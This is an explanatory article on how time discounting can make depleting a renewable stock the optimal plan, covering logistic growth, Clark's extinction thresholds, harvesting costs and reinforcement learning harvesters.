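# Time discounting and the incentive for learning agents to deplete renewable resources

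## What are renewable stocks, discounting and learning agents?

A renewable stock is a resource, such as the cod in a bay or the timber in a forest, that grows back at a rate that depends on how much of it is left. A harvester who takes no more than the growth can keep harvesting indefinitely. Time discounting means valuing a reward less the later it arrives. Economists use it to value investments, and programmers build it into many learning agents, which are software agents that learn from rewards.

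An agent that discounts future rewards can know exactly how a renewable stock grows, plan without error, and still do best by its own measure if it harvests until nothing is left. Suppose a stock of fish is worth 100 and grows by at most 5% a year, whatever its size. The agent can catch everything for 100 today, or harvest only the growth for at most 5 a year forever. If it discounts at 10% a year, those future harvests are worth at most 50 to it today, so it catches all the fish now.

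### How a stock grows

Write x for the size of the stock. The standard model, logistic growth, puts the amount that the stock adds per unit of time at

F(x) = rx(1 − x/K).

Here r is the intrinsic growth rate, the proportional rate at which the stock grows when it is very small. K is the carrying capacity, the size at which an unharvested stock stops growing. When x is tiny, the bracket is close to 1 and the stock grows at a proportional rate of nearly r, but it adds little in total because it is so small. Near K the stock is large, but it grows slowly because crowding has reduced the bracket almost to zero.

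Growth peaks at x = K/2, where the slope of the curve, F′(x) = r(1 − 2x/K), is zero. Growth at that point is rK/4. This is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest harvest that anyone can take every period without shrinking the stock.

Suppose a bay has a carrying capacity of 1,000 tonnes of fish and an intrinsic growth rate of 0.2 a year. At 500 tonnes the fish add 50 tonnes a year, and at either 900 or 100 tonnes they add 18. A fleet that catches 18 tonnes every year could hold the stock steady at 900 or 100 tonnes, but only the larger stock is safe. If a bad winter cuts the stock from 900 tonnes to 880, growth rises to about 21 tonnes, more than the catch, and the stock recovers. If it cuts the stock from 100 tonnes to 80, growth falls to about 15 tonnes, less than the catch, and the stock keeps shrinking until no fish are left. A fixed catch of 50 tonnes is precarious too, because once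 the stock dips below 500 tonnes, growth stays below the catch.

So a fleet can wipe out a stock through bad luck or bad measurement, even without discounting. In the puzzle, by contrast, the harvester measures everything correctly and depletes the stock anyway. The logistic curve is also a simplification, since many modern fishery models put the most productive size nearer 30% of the unfished stock than 50%.

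### Discount rates and discount factors

Economists usually describe impatience with a discount rate, ρ, the proportional rate at which the value of a reward falls with each unit of delay. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, uses a discount factor, γ, which is the weight on a reward one step later. The conversion is

γ = 1/(1 + ρ), or equivalently ρ = (1 − γ)/γ.

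The agent weights a reward k steps away by γ^k, so a high γ means a low discount rate and a patient agent.

Economics and reinforcement learning sometimes use "discount rate" for different quantities, which can mislead anyone who reads both. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2020), an American engineering college, use the term for the discount factor, γ. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) does the same, and gives its simulated harvesters a "discount rate" of 0.99. An economist who read that as an interest rate of 99% per step would calculate a discount factor of about 0.5, which means a reward loses about half its value with each step of delay. The harvesters are fairly patient, because their discount rate in the economist's sense is about 1% per step.

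The usual measure of how far ahead such an agent looks is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is the sum of the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on. At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps. A reward's value halves over a shorter delay, about 69 steps, because 0.99⁶⁹ is just under 0.5.

| Discount factor γ | Discount rate ρ per step | Effective horizon (steps) | Steps to halve a reward's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 2 | 1 |
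| 0.9 | 11.1% | 10 | 6.6 |
| 0.95 | 5.3% | 20 | 13.5 |
| 0.99 | 1.01% | 100 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 693 |

Rewards beyond the effective horizon still affect an agent's plans. *Control of Continuous Quantum Systems with Many Degrees of Freedom* (2022) notes that programmers often set γ at around 0.99. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, but a reward 100 steps away still has a weight of 0.37, and 37% of the total weight lies further off than that. The paper's description of the horizon as the point beyond which the agent does not plan is therefore too strong.

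*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines the horizon more carefully, as the smallest number of steps after which the remaining weight is at most a chosen share of the total. For constant γ, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives this number as the logarithm of that share to base γ, rounded up. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 69 steps if the share is one half and 459 steps if it is 1%. The rule of thumb of 100 steps falls between the two.

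The length of a step also matters. If a step is a year, γ = 0.99 means a discount rate of 1% a year, which is low by the standards of commercial investment. If a step is a day, the same γ compounds to roughly 3,800% a year. A programmer who copies 0.99 from one simulation to another without checking how fast the stock regrows per step may greatly change how patient the agent is.

### Agents that learn from rewards

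The standard model of a decision-maker acting over time is the Markov decision process. *A Tutorial Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a version in which the agent observes the current state at each step, chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on both. The state then changes in a way that depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The discounted return is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by its discount weight, and the problem is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted return.

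A fishery is easy to describe in these terms. The state is the stock x, the action is the harvest h, and the reward R is the value of the catch. The remaining fish, x − h, then grow according to F to give the next state.

Changing γ alone can change which policy is best. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with two branches. The left branch gives an immediate reward of 10. The right branch gives rewards of 0, 50 and then −50, for a discounted return of 50γ − 50γ². Setting this equal to 10 shows that the right branch is better only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. A very impatient agent goes left because the 50 is too far off. A very patient agent also goes left, since it counts the later loss almost in full.

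One reason to discount is that an endless sum of undiscounted rewards may be infinite, and infinite sums cannot be used to rank policies. The alternative is to fix an end date and add up the rewards until then. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) recommends this for tasks with a known end, to avoid "discounting bias", the systematic tilt towards short-term rewards. But a harvesting agent earns nothing for fish still in the water after the last step, so it has an incentive to catch them before then.

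Someone who knows the growth curve can calculate the best policy directly. A reinforcement learning agent does not know the curve and has to find a policy by trial and error. Q-learning is one of the simplest methods. The agent keeps a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it corrects one entry. *Feature Reinforcement Learning In Practice* (2011) writes out the error that drives the correction, and the full update is

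Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is a learning rate that sets how far each correction goes.

In the bay example, an agent finds 550 tonnes, catches 50, and leaves 500 to grow back to 550. If its estimate for doing this is 4,000, and its highest estimate for the next step is also 4,000, then with γ = 0.99 the reward plus the discounted future comes to 50 + 3,960 = 4,010. The error is 10, so a learning rate of 0.1 raises the estimate to 4,001. If the agent keeps repeating this harvest, the estimate settles at 5,000, where the error is zero. With γ = 0.9 it settles at 500. Catching all 550 tonnes at once is worth 550 under either setting. The less patient agent therefore ranks clearing the bay above holding the stock at its most productive size, though a policy in between is better for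 that agent than either.

Q-learning converges on the policy that maximizes the discounted return at the chosen γ if the agent tries every action in every state often enough and the learning rates satisfy certain conditions. If that policy depletes the resource, a learner that works perfectly will learn to deplete it. An agent that always takes the action with the highest current estimate tends to miss better ones, so programmers make it explore, for instance by sometimes choosing at random.

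Large problems have too many states for a table, so deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead. The guarantee no longer holds with a neural network, and Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists assuming that it does among the field's practical pitfalls.

### Several agents, one stock

Many stocks have more than one user. A common-pool resource is a stock from which it is hard to exclude users, and where each unit one user takes is unavailable to the others. Ocean fisheries and groundwater are the usual examples. The corresponding model is a Markov game, in which several agents act at once, each receives its own reward, and their joint actions determine the next state.

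Herrmann and Abel (2025), in *Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define their subject as the search for optimal policies for two or more agents in a shared environment. Perolat and colleagues ask the more descriptive question of what ordinary self-interested learners end up doing. Their agents are independent learners: each trains on its own reward and treats the other agents as part of its environment. For a boat in a fishing fleet, that environment changes as the other boats learn, so the same action in the same state can have different consequences from one month of training to the next. This violates the assumption behind the Markov decision process, so Q-learning is no longer guaranteed to converge.

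### Where the subject came from

The economics began with fisheries. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced overfishing to the lack of an owner, because boats keep joining an unowned fishery until no profit is left. In the same year, the biologist Milner Schaefer published the growth model behind the maximum sustainable yield, which he called the "maximum equilibrium catch", in *Some aspects of the dynamics of populations* (Schaefer, 1954). Economists now speak of the Gordon–Schaefer model. Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024), in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, went through both men's letters and found that Schaefer put logistic growth into Gordon's model in 1957, whereas the usual account is that Gordon added costs and revenues to Schaefer's biology. Gordon's equations did not include time, and Gordon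 seems not to have known Schaefer's work.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the problem famous with his 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons". Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out that William Forster Lloyd had already lectured on it in the 1830s, and that Hardin does not mention Gordon or the economist Anthony Scott, who are usually credited with the modern theory. Karpoff (2021) calls the essay "widely influential but conceptually flawed" and prefers the earlier economists' analysis, which is based on property rights.

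Giving the stock to a single owner does not always protect it, because extinction can sometimes be the owner's most profitable choice. Clark (1973) showed this in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* and in an article in *Science* the same year.

Work on learning agents followed four decades later. *Integration of Path-Dependency in a Simple Learning Model* (Udumyan and Ami, 2014) placed agents with a very simple learning rule in a Gordon–Schaefer fishery. *Modeling experiential learning* (Lindkvist and Norberg, 2014) compared learning by doing with optimal management of a renewable resource. *Strategies for sustainable management of renewable resources during environmental change* (Lindkvist, Ekeberg and Norberg, 2017) applied reinforcement learning to the same kind of problem, and Perolat and colleagues (2017) applied deep reinforcement learning to a stock shared by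 a group.

Perolat and colleagues write that a lone agent that depletes its own resource "could always" do better by harvesting more sustainably. That may well be true of their game, where the resource regrows quickly and γ is 0.99, but as a general claim it conflicts with Clark's result.

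## When does a sole harvester gain most by wiping out its stock?

In the standard model, a sole harvester gains most by wiping out its stock only if its discount rate is at least as high as the stock's intrinsic growth rate and it can take the last animals without a loss. Both conditions come from two papers Clark published in 1973, one in the *Journal of Political Economy* and the other in *Science*.

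Many economists then saw overfishing as a problem of unowned fisheries. James Crutchfield and Arnold Zellner, who studied the Pacific halibut fishery in 1962, concluded that a private owner would never fish a stock below the size that gives the maximum sustainable yield, however high the owner's discount rate. In *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, Munro and Sumaila (2015) recount how Clark, their frequent co-author, disputed this in 1971. In the 1973 papers, Clark went further and showed that a rational owner could engage in what Munro and Sumaila call "the ultimate in asset stripping" by driving a stock to the brink of extinction.

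Much depends on what the owner wants to maximize. If fish cost more to catch as they become scarce, an owner who wants the highest yearly profit will keep the stock above its most productive size. Clark thought it more reasonable to assume that an owner maximizes present value, the sum of all future profits, each discounted for delay. Such an owner compares keeping the fish with whatever else the money from selling them could buy.

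### The stock as an asset

A fish stock is an investment for its owner, who can leave a tonne of fish in the water to grow and breed, or catch it, sell it and invest the money at the rate ρ.

Suppose for now that fishing costs nothing and the price of fish never changes. If the owner leaves one extra tonne in the water for good, yearly growth changes by F′(x), the slope of the growth curve, and the owner can catch that much more every year. An income of F′(x) a year forever is worth F′(x)/ρ today, while the tonne itself is worth one tonne. Leaving it in the water therefore pays as long as F′(x) is greater than ρ. The best stock to hold, x*, is the one at which the two are equal:

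F′(x*) = ρ.

For logistic growth this becomes r(1 − 2x*/K) = ρ, which gives

x* = (K/2)(1 − ρ/r).

An owner who does not discount future profits keeps the stock at K/2, half the carrying capacity, where growth peaks. Any positive discount rate ρ puts the best stock below that, contrary to what Crutchfield and Zellner believed. The best stock falls to zero when ρ reaches r, the intrinsic growth rate. The growth curve has its steepest slope, r, where the stock is smallest, so an owner who can earn more than r elsewhere gains more by selling a fish and investing the money than by leaving it to breed, whatever the stock size.

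A cleverer plan, such as fishing in pulses, does no better. The catch at any moment equals growth minus the change in the stock. Substituting this into the present value and integrating by parts gives

present value = x₀ + ∫ e^(−ρt) [F(x) − ρx] dt,

where x₀ is the starting stock and the price is 1. The x₀ is what the owner would get by selling every fish today. The bracket is the stock's growth minus the interest that the owner forgoes by keeping the money in fish. The owner cannot change x₀, so the best plan makes the bracket as large as possible at every moment, which means moving to x* as fast as possible and staying there. If ρ is at least r, the bracket is negative for every stock above zero, and the owner does best to catch everything at once.

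### A worked example

Take a stock with a carrying capacity of 100, an intrinsic growth rate of 0.05 a year and a price of 1, with no harvesting costs. It starts at 50, its most productive size, where it yields 1.25 a year.

At a discount rate of 2.5%, catching 1.25 fish a year forever is worth 1.25/0.025 = 50. Catching all 50 fish today is also worth 50. The owner does better by catching 25 fish now and then harvesting only the annual growth of the remaining 25. That growth is 0.9375 fish a year, which is worth 0.9375/0.025 = 37.5, so the whole plan is worth 62.5.

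| Discount rate | Best stock to hold | Value of the best plan | Value of the maximum sustainable yield forever | Value of catching everything now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 130 | 125 | 50 |
| 2.5% | 25 | 62.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 4% | 10 | 51.25 | 31.25 | 50 |
| 5% | 0 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 10% | 0 | 50 | 12.5 | 50 |

The stock size that is best for the owner shrinks steadily as the discount rate rises, so an owner can do great damage at rates well below those that make extinction the best plan. At 4%, the best plan removes four-fifths of the starting stock. That plan is worth only 1.25 more than catching everything, so an owner who slightly overestimated the discount rate or underestimated the growth rate could clear the stock and lose little.

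The same rule can require the owner to stop fishing when the stock is already low. If the discount rate is 2.5% and only 5 fish remain, the owner should catch none until the stock reaches 25, which takes about 37 years. That plan is worth about 14.9 today, against 5 for catching the remaining fish. Munro and Sumaila call such a closure "draconian" and say that readers are right to feel uneasy about it, since the simple model leaves out the boats and crews that would stand idle. Nævdal and Skonhoft (2018), in *New insights from the canonical fisheries model*, prove that when r exceeds ρ, the value of one more fish rises without limit as the stock approaches zero. When ρ exceeds r and fishing costs nothing, one more fish is worth only its price, however few are left.

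An agent that acts in steps follows the same rule. If it leaves s fish, they grow to s + F(s) by the next step, so one more fish left behind is worth γ(1 + F′(s)) to it now. At the best s, this equals 1, the value of catching the fish now, so F′(s) = (1 − γ)/γ, which is the discount rate per step. In the earlier bay example, where r is 0.2, an agent with γ = 0.9 that finds 550 tonnes should catch about 328 and leave 222, then catch about 35 at every later step. This plan is worth 639, against 550 for clearing the bay. If γ is 1/1.2 (about 0.83) or lower, the agent does best to clear the bay.

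### Harvesting costs

Boats usually have to search longer as fish become scarce, so the cost of catching a fish, c(x), depends on the stock x. If each fish sells for a price p, holding the stock at x earns a yearly profit of (p − c(x))F(x).

An extra fish left in the water now changes that profit in two ways, by altering growth and by making the rest of the catch cheaper. Together they add (p − c(x))F′(x) − c′(x)F(x) a year. At the best stock this income, divided by ρ, equals the profit from catching the extra fish today, p − c(x). Rearranging gives

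F′(x) − c′(x)F(x)/(p − c(x)) = ρ.

Costs fall as the stock grows, so c′(x) is negative and the cost term adds to the return on fish left in the water. Munro and Sumaila call this term the marginal stock effect. Clark and Munro published the equation in 1975, and economists now call it the golden rule of fisheries management.

The cost term can make a large difference. Suppose K = 100, r = 0.05 and the price is 1, as before, but each fish costs 10/x to catch, or 0.2 when the stock is 50. An owner who does not discount then holds 55 fish, more than the most productive stock. The best stock is about 37 at a discount rate of 2.5% and 25 at 5%, where an owner without costs would have caught everything. Even at 50% a year it is about 11. It never falls below 10, because each fish would then cost more to catch than it sells for.

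*Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026), a review of the field, explains that as the discount rate rises from zero towards infinity, the best stock moves from the level with the highest yearly profit towards the open-access level, where an unowned fishery would settle. The review infers that an owner may liquidate the whole stock if other assets pay more than the fish can grow. This is right only if the open-access level is zero. In the example that level is 10, and the fish survive even when the owner's discount rate is ten times their growth rate.

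A high discount rate makes wiping out the stock the most profitable choice only if the last fish also sells for at least what it costs to catch (p ≥ c(0)). A simulated stock that costs nothing to harvest always meets this condition, so the most profitable choice depends only on how the stock's growth rate compares with the discount rate.

### Why the threshold can be as high as 2r

Accounts of Clark's result disagree about how high the discount rate has to be, and the two thresholds they give apply to different costs. Munro and Sumaila write in their main text that extinction is optimal if ρ is greater than r and the last fish are profitable. In a footnote, they give Clark's more rigorous condition as ρ greater than 2r. Struben, in *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources*, quotes the *Science* paper, which also requires a discount rate above twice the "maximum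 reproductive potential".

To see why, compare holding a stock of x forever with fishing it down to nothing. Write m(x) = p − c(x) for the profit on a fish caught when the stock is x. Holding the stock is worth m(x)F(x)/ρ. Fishing it out earns the profit on each fish in turn, which is the area under the curve m between zero and x. Call that area Z(x). Fishing it out is the better choice if

ρ > m(x)F(x)/Z(x).

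If costs do not depend on the stock, each fish yields the same profit, so Z(x) is m(x) times x. The right-hand side is then F(x)/x, the proportional growth rate, which never exceeds r. Any discount rate above r therefore makes extinction optimal.

If the profit per fish falls steadily as the stock thins and is almost zero for the last fish, the area under the curve is a triangle with area half of m(x) times x. Fishing the stock out then earns only half as much as before, relative to the profit from holding it, and the right-hand side can come close to 2r. Clark assumed that costs rise at an increasing rate as the stock thins. The area is then at least as large as the triangle, so the right-hand side cannot exceed 2r. A discount rate above 2r is therefore always enough to make wiping out the stock the most profitable choice when the last fish are profitable, while a rate between r and 2r may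 or may not be enough.

In the worked example, the cost of catching a fish falls linearly from c(0), when the stock is almost gone, to zero at the carrying capacity. If c(0) is 0.90, extinction becomes the best plan at a discount rate of about 6%. If c(0) is 0.99, that threshold is about 8.3%. As c(0) approaches the price of a fish, the threshold approaches 10%, which is twice the growth rate.

Clark's paper in the *Journal of Political Economy* uses yearly steps, so its condition is slightly different. There, 1 + ρ must exceed (1 + r)², which puts the threshold for ρ only slightly above 2r when r is small.

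These derivations assume that growth is predictable and that the price does not depend on the size of the catch. Random shocks can change the answer, and so can benefits that rise more slowly as the catch grows. In the second case, Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser found in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* that the size of the starting stock also matters.

### The blue whale

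Clark's main example was the blue whale, which breeds slowly. Its population grows by at most about 10% a year, so the condition becomes 1 + ρ > 1.1² = 1.21. An owner of all the world's blue whales who discounted at more than 21% a year would gain most by hunting them to extinction, provided the last whales were worth catching. The owner might not have to catch every whale, because a small enough population may die out on its own.

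Extinction becomes certain to pay at a discount rate of 21% a year, provided the last whales are still profitable to catch. A return that high is hard to sustain, but the threshold is 10% if whales cost about the same to catch however few there are. An owner with a much lower rate could still cut the population severely. With logistic growth and no harvesting costs, the best stock at a discount rate of 5% is a quarter of the carrying capacity.

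The calculation also holds the price of whales constant. Perrings and Kinzig (2018), in *Biological Conservation and Economic Theory*, connect it to the economist Harold Hotelling's 1931 rule for minerals. The owner of a mine leaves ore in the ground if its value is rising at least as fast as other investments. The owner of a living stock also gains from its growth, so if the price rises at a rate g and harvesting is free, the best stock satisfies F′(x) = ρ − g. In the worked example, a price that rises by 2.5% a year would lead an owner with a discount rate of 5% to keep 25 fish instead of none. Perrings and Kinzig point out that Clark assumed no such rise for whales, which left the growing cost of finding the remaining animals as the only obstacle to extinction.

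A rising price protects the stock only if the owner expects it to keep rising and is able to wait. Scarcity may well raise the price of whale products, but buyers can also switch to substitutes, so assuming a constant price is a simplification that could be wrong in either direction.

Struben instead objects that people cite Clark's paper as the truth about whaling, although it describes a perfectly rational owner and compares long-run outcomes. Real firms misjudge whale numbers and take months to change the size of a fleet. This is a fair objection to using the model as history, but it does little to support the idea that ownership protects a stock, because an owner who overestimates the population or cannot shrink a fleet quickly may well take more than the optimal catch in the model.

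The history of whaling does not test Clark's result. Whalers killed almost three million whales in the twentieth century, but nobody owned the whales, and competition gave each whaler a separate reason to overhunt. Clark showed that removing this competition would not have guaranteed conservation. A government that managed the whales would face the same calculation as a private owner, but Munro and Sumaila would expect it to be more careful, because it should have a lower discount rate and should count the value people place on the species' existence.

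### Can the last animals ever be caught at a profit?

Clark's result would have little practical importance if scarce animals always became too expensive to catch. In 1977, the economist Vernon Smith seemed to show that the problem was more general. In his model, extinction is optimal for any species that grows slowly enough, with no explicit condition on the cost of the last catch.

Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, traced this to Smith's assumptions about harvest technology. Smith assumed that doubling both the number of fishers and the number of fish exactly doubles the catch, and that each extra fisher adds less to the catch than the one before. A small crew working a small stock then catches as much per fisher as a proportionally larger crew working a larger stock. Some crew is therefore small enough to fish at a profit however few fish remain.

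Smith's assumption is natural for factories and their machines, but Sinn thought it was wrong for fishing and called applying it there "doing mathematics, not economics". Doubling the fishers, the fish and the size of the sea would double the catch, but the sea does not grow. With twice as many fishers and twice as many fish in the same water, each fisher catches more, so the total catch more than doubles. There is also little reason for the catch per fisher to fall when more people fish the same stock, unless they get in each other's way.

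Sinn replaced it with an assumption from Gordon's 1954 paper, that each fisher's catch depends on the stock and not on how many others are fishing. Each fisher's catch then falls towards zero as the stock vanishes, and the cost per fish rises without limit. Harvesting therefore loses money below some positive stock level, so extinction is never optimal, however slowly the species grows.

A formula that Munro and Sumaila use makes the difference easier to see. They write the catch as

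h = qE^α x^β,

where E is fishing effort and q is a constant. The exponent α sets how the catch responds to effort, and β sets how it responds to the stock. In this formula Smith's assumption means that α + β = 1, with both exponents positive. Gordon's means that α = 1 and β is positive, so their sum is greater than 1.

A harvester can shrink a stock only by catching fish faster than the stock grows, and that growth is about rx when the stock size x is small. The effort needed per fish to match this growth is proportional to x raised to the power (1 − α − β)/α. If α + β is greater than 1, the exponent is negative and the cost per fish rises without limit as the stock falls. If the sum is exactly 1, the cost levels off, and if it is less than 1, the cost falls. Munro and Sumaila report a corresponding result from Clark and colleagues, that no discount rate makes extinction optimal when α +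 β is greater than 1, but some combinations of prices, costs and discount rates do when it is 1 or less.

Which case applies depends largely on how the animals behave. Sinn accepted Gordon's assumption for fish scattered across the ocean but had reservations about animals that gather in groups, such as the Peruvian anchovy. A boat that finds a shoal can fill its nets even if few shoals are left, so β is close to zero. *Range contraction enables harvesting to extinction* (2014) examines animals that occupy a smaller area as their numbers fall, so the survivors remain easy to find. As a population shrinks, each animal may take more effort to catch, but fewer need to be caught to cancel the population's growth. When β is less than 1, the smaller harvest saves more effort than the harder catching adds, so the total cost of holding down the population falls as the animals become rarer.

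Sinn also accepted that Clark's result would apply wherever catches stay profitable to the end, and added another way a species could go extinct. Some species cannot recover once their numbers fall below a minimum. If harvesting is still profitable at that point, the species can die out even though catching the last animals would be very expensive.

Researchers later had the same argument about real fisheries. In 2007 the economist Quentin Grafton and colleagues published evidence in *Science* that the most profitable stock is larger than the one that gives the maximum sustainable yield, and that high discount rates pose no threat of extinction. Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010), in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*, replied that fears of extinction under private ownership are "regrettably, not baseless". In a comment on that paper, Grafton and colleagues (2010) answered that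 nobody can presume extinction. They showed that the best stock may exceed the one that gives the maximum sustainable yield even with very slow growth and a much higher discount rate.

Both claims can be true. If fish in the worked example cost 60/x to catch, fishing loses money whenever the stock is below 60, so even the most impatient owner leaves at least 60, more than the 50 that would give the highest yield. If harvesting costs nothing, the same owner takes everything. The dispute is therefore about how costs change with stock size in actual fisheries, and Grafton's own figures weaken the optimists' case. Munro and Sumaila note that in the 2007 article's model of one fishery, the estimated values of α and β sum to exactly 1, which is low enough for extinction to be optimal at some prices, costs and discount rates.

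## When does comparing the growth rate with the discount rate give the wrong answer?

Comparing the two rates can give the wrong answer when each addition to the catch brings less benefit than the last, when a stock grows slowly at low numbers, when growth is random, or when the harvester has to pay for equipment. Clark's rule in its simplest form, that extinction is the best plan once the discount rate ρ reaches the intrinsic growth rate r, does not account for any of these conditions. Some of them can save a stock even when ρ is far above r, while others can make extinction the best plan when ρ is below r.

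### When extra fish are worth less and less

In the simple model, each fish is worth the same however large the catch. In real markets, a large catch pushes down the price, so selling the whole stock at once is less attractive than the model implies.

A price that falls as the catch grows may only slow the depletion. Suppose a stock grows by 5% a year whatever its size, and the harvester discounts at 10% a year. If every fish is worth the same, the harvester catches them all now. If the benefit is the logarithm of the catch, so that each doubling of the catch adds the same benefit, the best plan is to catch 10% of the remaining fish each year. The stock then shrinks by 5% a year, halving about every 14 years and approaching zero.

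The stock can survive if the benefit stops rising at some size of catch. Suppose K = 100 and r = 0.05, and that catching more than one fish a year adds no profit. Even a harvester that cares nothing for the future will then catch only one a year. The stock grows by more than that at any size between about 28 and 72, so it settles at about 72 if it starts above 28 and dies out if it starts below 28. A large enough starting stock can therefore survive even an infinite discount rate, as Cropper and colleagues found in 1979. They also found that when ρ is above r, extinction is the best plan only if the stock starts small.

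### When scarce animals breed slowly

Under logistic growth, a stock grows proportionally fastest when it is smallest. In many species, however, proportional growth slows at low numbers, for instance because scarce animals have trouble finding mates. For these species r is not the highest growth rate the stock can reach, so comparing r with ρ can make depletion look optimal when the stock is worth keeping.

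An example comes from Olson and Roy (1996), in *On Conservation of Renewable Resources with Stock-Dependent Return and Nonconcave Production*. Scaled to a carrying capacity of 100, their stock grows at a proportional rate of

(0.1 + x/100)(1 − x/100).

This is 10% when the stock is almost gone, rises to about 30% at a stock of 45, and falls to zero at 100.

Suppose that fish cost nothing to catch, their price is constant, and the harvester discounts at 25% a year. Under the simple rule, the harvester should catch everything, since r is 10%. But a stock of 50 yields 15 fish a year, which is worth 15/0.25 = 60, while catching all 50 today is worth 50, so a harvester that finds 50 fish should keep them.

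But if the harvester finds only 5 fish, catching them now is worth more than waiting, because they would take so long to reach 50. The dividing line is about 7.5 fish. A stock of that size needs a little over eight years to grow to 50, and a plan worth 60 at that point is worth 7.5 today, the same as the harvester would get by catching the fish now.

Resource economists call this dividing line a safe standard of conservation. A harvester does best to conserve a stock that starts above the line, but may do best to wipe out one that starts below it. Clark conjectured that such a level exists, and Mukul Majumdar and Tapan Mitra proved it in the early 1980s. When benefits are proportional to the catch and do not depend on the stock, the line exists if the discount rate ρ is between the intrinsic growth rate and the highest proportional growth rate, here between 10% and about 30%. From any starting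 stock, conservation is best at lower discount rates and extinction is best at higher ones.

"Safe" describes the harvester's incentives more than the stock's biology. In the example, a stock of five fish would recover if the harvester left it alone. Olson and Roy suggest that a tax, restocking or a temporary ban could help a stock that has fallen below the line.

They also let the harvester's return depend on the size of the stock, for example because plentiful fish are cheaper to catch. With the same growth curve and a discount rate of 10%, conservation is then best from any starting stock, although the harvester has to stop fishing for a while if the stock is low. At 45%, conservation is still best if the starting stock is above a threshold, even though the stock never grows at more than about 30%.

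At 47%, extinction is best for the harvester when the stock is small or large, and conservation is best only in between. In this example, a larger stock today makes it less worthwhile to leave fish for tomorrow. A harvester with a very large stock would want to catch so much that the remainder fell into the range where extinction is best, so it does better to take everything immediately.

### When the stock is close to the point of no return

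Cropper (1988) proved in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* that, for a species that cannot recover below some minimum viable stock, extinction can be the best plan at any positive discount rate, however low. The stock has to start close enough to the minimum, and the harvester must be able to profit from fishing it below that level.

The reason is that the stock barely grows when it is just above the minimum. Suppose that the minimum is 100 tonnes and that the surplus above it grows by at most 5% a year. A stock of 101 tonnes needs at least 106 years to reach 300, and a stock of 100.5 tonnes needs about 14 years more. The wait grows without limit as the starting stock approaches the minimum, so the present value of waiting shrinks towards zero, while the profit from fishing the stock out now does not.

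The economists Tracy Lewis and Richard Schmalensee had stated this theorem in 1977, but in their proof they overlooked the possibility that the value of conserving the stock might jump at the minimum. Cropper corrected the proof by working out how long the stock would take to recover.

As Sinn noted, the high cost of catching the last few animals may not save such a species, but a large fixed cost of fishing can, by making it unprofitable to push the stock below the minimum.

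Cropper points out that years of open-access fishing may leave a stock near its minimum. A single profit-maximizing owner who then took over the fishery could drive the stock extinct, even if the same owner would have conserved a healthy stock.

### When growth is random

A harvester has less reason to leave fish in the water if they may not survive. Suppose a stock grows by 5% a year, costs nothing to harvest, and faces a 3% chance each year that disease will kill all of it. A harvester with a discount rate of 3% should discount future catches at about 6% to account for the risk of disease. Because 6% is more than the growth rate, the best plan is to catch everything now, even though the harvester's own discount rate is below the growth rate.

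The biologists Russell Lande, Steinar Engen and Bernt-Erik Sæther reached a similar conclusion in *Nature* in 1994. They found that "immediate harvesting to extinction" is often the best plan in fluctuating populations, even when the discount rate is below the threshold from models without randomness. They saw this as a strong argument against discounting when planning the use of living resources. A discount rate too low to make extinction the best plan can still hasten it, because discounting leads the harvester to keep a smaller stock, which is more vulnerable to a run of bad years.

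Random growth can also be a reason to harvest more cautiously. Alvarez and Hening (2018), in *Optimal Sustainable Harvesting of Populations in Random Environments*, studied populations that fluctuate but cannot die out by chance alone. The best policy is to take everything above a fixed stock level and nothing below it, which is known as constant escapement. They proved that larger fluctuations raise this level for a harvester maximizing its long-run average catch.

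For example, take a stock with K = 1,000 and r = 0.1. Without shocks, the harvester should hold it at 500 and catch 25 a year. If the growth rate fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points a year, their formula gives a ceiling of about 797 and an average catch of about 16. The harvester can catch the excess when the stock is too large but can only wait for it to grow when it is too small, so a ceiling of 500 would leave the stock below its most productive size most of the time.

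Alvarez and Hening also proved that if a population's growth rate at low numbers exceeds the harvester's discount rate, the level falls as the discount rate rises, as it does without shocks.

How much the level falls depends on the species. Mendelssohn (1982), in *Discount Factors and Risk Aversion in Managing Random Fish Populations*, calculated the best policies for a model of Alaskan salmon with discount factors from 0.99 down to 0.70, which correspond to discount rates from 1% to 43% per period. With logarithmic benefits, the best number of fish to leave was the same under the highest and lowest factors at 50 of the model's 100 stock sizes, and differed by the smallest possible step at the others. The small difference is less surprising given that each salmon left to spawn in the model produces about four fish when the stock is small, a return far higher than even a 43% discount rate.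 The model had no state with zero fish, so it could not show whether discounting would lead to extinction.

### How attitudes to risk change the answer

In Mendelssohn's model, the shape of the benefit function mattered more than the discount rate. A risk-averse harvester took more from small runs and less from large ones than a risk-neutral one, which made the catch steadier from year to year.

Attitudes to risk can also decide whether the stock survives. In 2006 Tapan Mitra and Santanu Roy derived conditions for conserving a stock whose growth is random. These conditions depend on both the growth function and the benefit function. Later they isolated the role of relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly the value of an extra fish falls as the catch grows. Relative risk aversion is zero if every fish is worth the same and one if benefits are logarithmic.

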